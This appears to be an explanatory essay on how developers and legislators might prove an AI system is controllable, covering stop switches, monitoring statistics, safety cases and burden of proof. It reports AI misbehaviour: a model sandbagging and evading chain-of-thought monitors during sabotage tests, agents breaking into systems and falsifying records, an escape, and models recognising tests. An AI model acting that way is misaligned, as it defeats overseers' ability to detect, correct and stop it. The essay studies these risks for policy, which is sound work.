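Evaluation awareness is a much smaller problem if the stop command doesn't need the model's cooperation. In November, OpenAI described a system called the Control Room. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, it can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control sits in the machines that run the models, so, as with a power cut, it doesn't matter whether a model thinks the command is a test. An inspector could check the 35-second limit with a few thousand trials, but they would not cover a copy of the model running on somebody else's machines.

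The arithmetic therefore works well for the simplest part of control, which is being able to stop a system. But OpenAI could probably have stopped the test runs in July as well. To prove that it would also notice a problem in time, a developer has to test its monitoring, and the evidence about monitoring has been getting worse.

Much of that monitoring relies on reading the models' chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that this has become less useful. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI asked it to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's technical documentation as calling this decline a "substantial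 decrease".

OpenAI got these results mostly by instructing Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's finding that Astra keeps to its limits better than Sol did is reassuring, but it also depends on tests and monitoring, which may well record fewer violations if they have become worse at detecting them.

Some researchers expect this to get worse. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same network layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without producing readable text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, warned senators in September that the tools for detecting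 misaligned AI are degrading (Hobbhahn 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*).

According to Krishnan, METR's president told the same hearing that people often can't supervise agents in detail themselves. A developer that uses AI systems to monitor its agents instead has to prove that the monitoring works, so it needs to know how many misdeeds the monitoring misses. If the monitoring catches 95 of every 100 break-ins and the off switch works 999 times in 1,000, the developer stops about 94.9 per cent of break-ins. A perfect switch would raise that only to 95 per cent.

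OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. With another 35 seconds for the Control Room, the process could take slightly more than an hour from detection. If a law set a deadline of one hour from an agent's first forbidden act, OpenAI could miss it even while meeting all its own targets.

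### When the proof has to happen

A legislature can ask for proof after something has gone wrong, or before anyone uses the system. It can also presume that a system is uncontrollable until its developer shows otherwise.

Most of the statistics are unnecessary for proving a failure of control that has already happened. If an agent broke into a company and ran for a week, nobody needs 299 trials to show that control failed that time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is relying on this kind of proof in its lawsuit over the July attack. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". If the court granted the order, the next unauthorised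 entry would be fairly easy to prove as a breach.

The drawback is that the law does nothing until somebody has been harmed or put in danger. The person suing also has to prove the case from records that the developer holds, and in July the agents had falsified some of those. OpenAI now recommends storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. SB 53 relies largely on proof after the event, and its deception clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

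Certification requires proof in advance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for airliners. The United States has nothing comparable for AI. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, which the government introduced in August, and a bipartisan House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. An inspector could certify that ability quite easily by testing the switch.

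But a certificate based on tests of the final model would have come too late in July, because the attack happened much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. An inspector can't test a model before it exists, though, and the developer has to run the model to train it. The practical answer is to certify in stages, with stricter containment while less is known about the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also believes that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them.

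If the law presumes that a system is uncontrollable, it can restrict the system before anyone has finished testing it, and the developer has to rebut the presumption with evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same principle on a smaller scale, because staff must pause a training run after an alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. It suggested that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). It would help set the thresholds using a model's perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Because perplexity measures ability rather than control, it could determine when a developer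 has to supply proof but couldn't serve as that proof.

The main objection to a presumption is that it can become a ban. If a statute demanded proof that a system would always obey, no developer could supply it, and harmless systems would be blocked along with dangerous ones. Even a reasonable standard can slow development. After the escape in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and it has since argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals. Legislators also risk choosing the wrong test. The Carnegie report that Ziosi helped write describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies but waiting leaves the public exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence first, but SB 53 did not require a report on the July attack, which weakens that argument.

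### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries have long had to justify systems, such as nuclear reactors, that they can't test exhaustively. One of their methods is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it similarly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and stress that it concerns a particular context.

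A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something that an inspector can examine. For example, a developer might claim that its staff can stop any agent in its test network within an hour of a break-in. It would then have to argue that:

- the monitor notices break-ins, with results from staged attacks;
- somebody answers the alert, with records from drills;
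- the stop command works, with a few thousand trials;
- no agent can leave a copy running elsewhere, with an engineer's analysis of the network.

This is more useful than a single score because a perfect result for the stop command would not hide the lack of evidence for the monitor. A developer also doesn't have to prove everything by counting trial results. For example, an engineer can show that a machine has no cable to the internet without running 299 trials.

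The hardest parts of a safety case concern what the model might be hiding. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that people would detect subversive reasoning. Much of the rest depends on the fourth claim, because a developer that can't detect an attempt has no good basis for claiming that there were none. OpenAI's findings about Astra weaken the fourth claim.

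OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It accepts that safety cases for AI can't easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody had predicted.

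The detailed guidelines address some of the problems above. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further training. Automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's chain of thought, since a model penalised for suspicious reasoning might learn to leave that reasoning out. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on possible flaws in each safety case. Several senior people then review it, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

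A rule that lets any reviewer stop the run puts a heavy burden on the people who want it to continue. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which has a lot of money at stake, and the guidelines cover only one stage of training. In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving some access to Apollo Research, METR and two other outside assessors. Apollo will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask for confidential information to be removed, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

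### Who loses when nobody can prove it

Suppose a statute requires 95 per cent confidence that an AI agent will obey a stop command at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A developer runs 1,000 independent trials without a failure and applies to deploy the agent in a hospital.

The developer has not proved that the agent meets the standard, because that takes 2,995 trials without a failure. With 1,000 such trials, it can claim only about 99.7 per cent. A regulator couldn't prove that the agent falls short either, because it has no failures to point to, and an agent that exactly met the standard would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. The result therefore depends entirely on who has the burden of proof.

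| | Regulator must prove that the agent falls short | Developer must prove that it meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Result after 1,000 clean trials** | The hospital may use it | The hospital may not use it |
| **If the agent really obeys 99.95% of the time** | Correct | A good agent stays out of use |
| **If the agent really obeys 99.8% of the time** | A substandard agent goes to work | Correct |

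American law already uses both approaches for pills. The maker of a new drug has to show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. To take a dietary supplement off the market, the government generally has to prove that it is unsafe.

The required level of confidence also matters. If the statute required only 50 per cent, 693 clean trials would be enough and the developer would win. This differs from the usual civil standard, whether something is more likely than not, because a judge applying that standard also considers everything else she knows about the agent, including what happened the last time the developer made such a claim.

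In this example, the developer could settle the matter by running another 1,995 trials. The burden of proof matters far more when extra trials wouldn't help. Suppose the developer completes all 2,995 without a failure, but the agent's chain of thought mentions a possible test in half of them. The regulator argues that those trials don't count, and the developer replies that the agent would have stopped even if it hadn't suspected a test. Neither can prove the other wrong, and repeating the trials wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If the regulator has the burden of proof, the hospital can use the agent. If the developer has it, the hospital can't use the agent until there is a test that the agent doesn't recognise or a switch that works without its cooperation.
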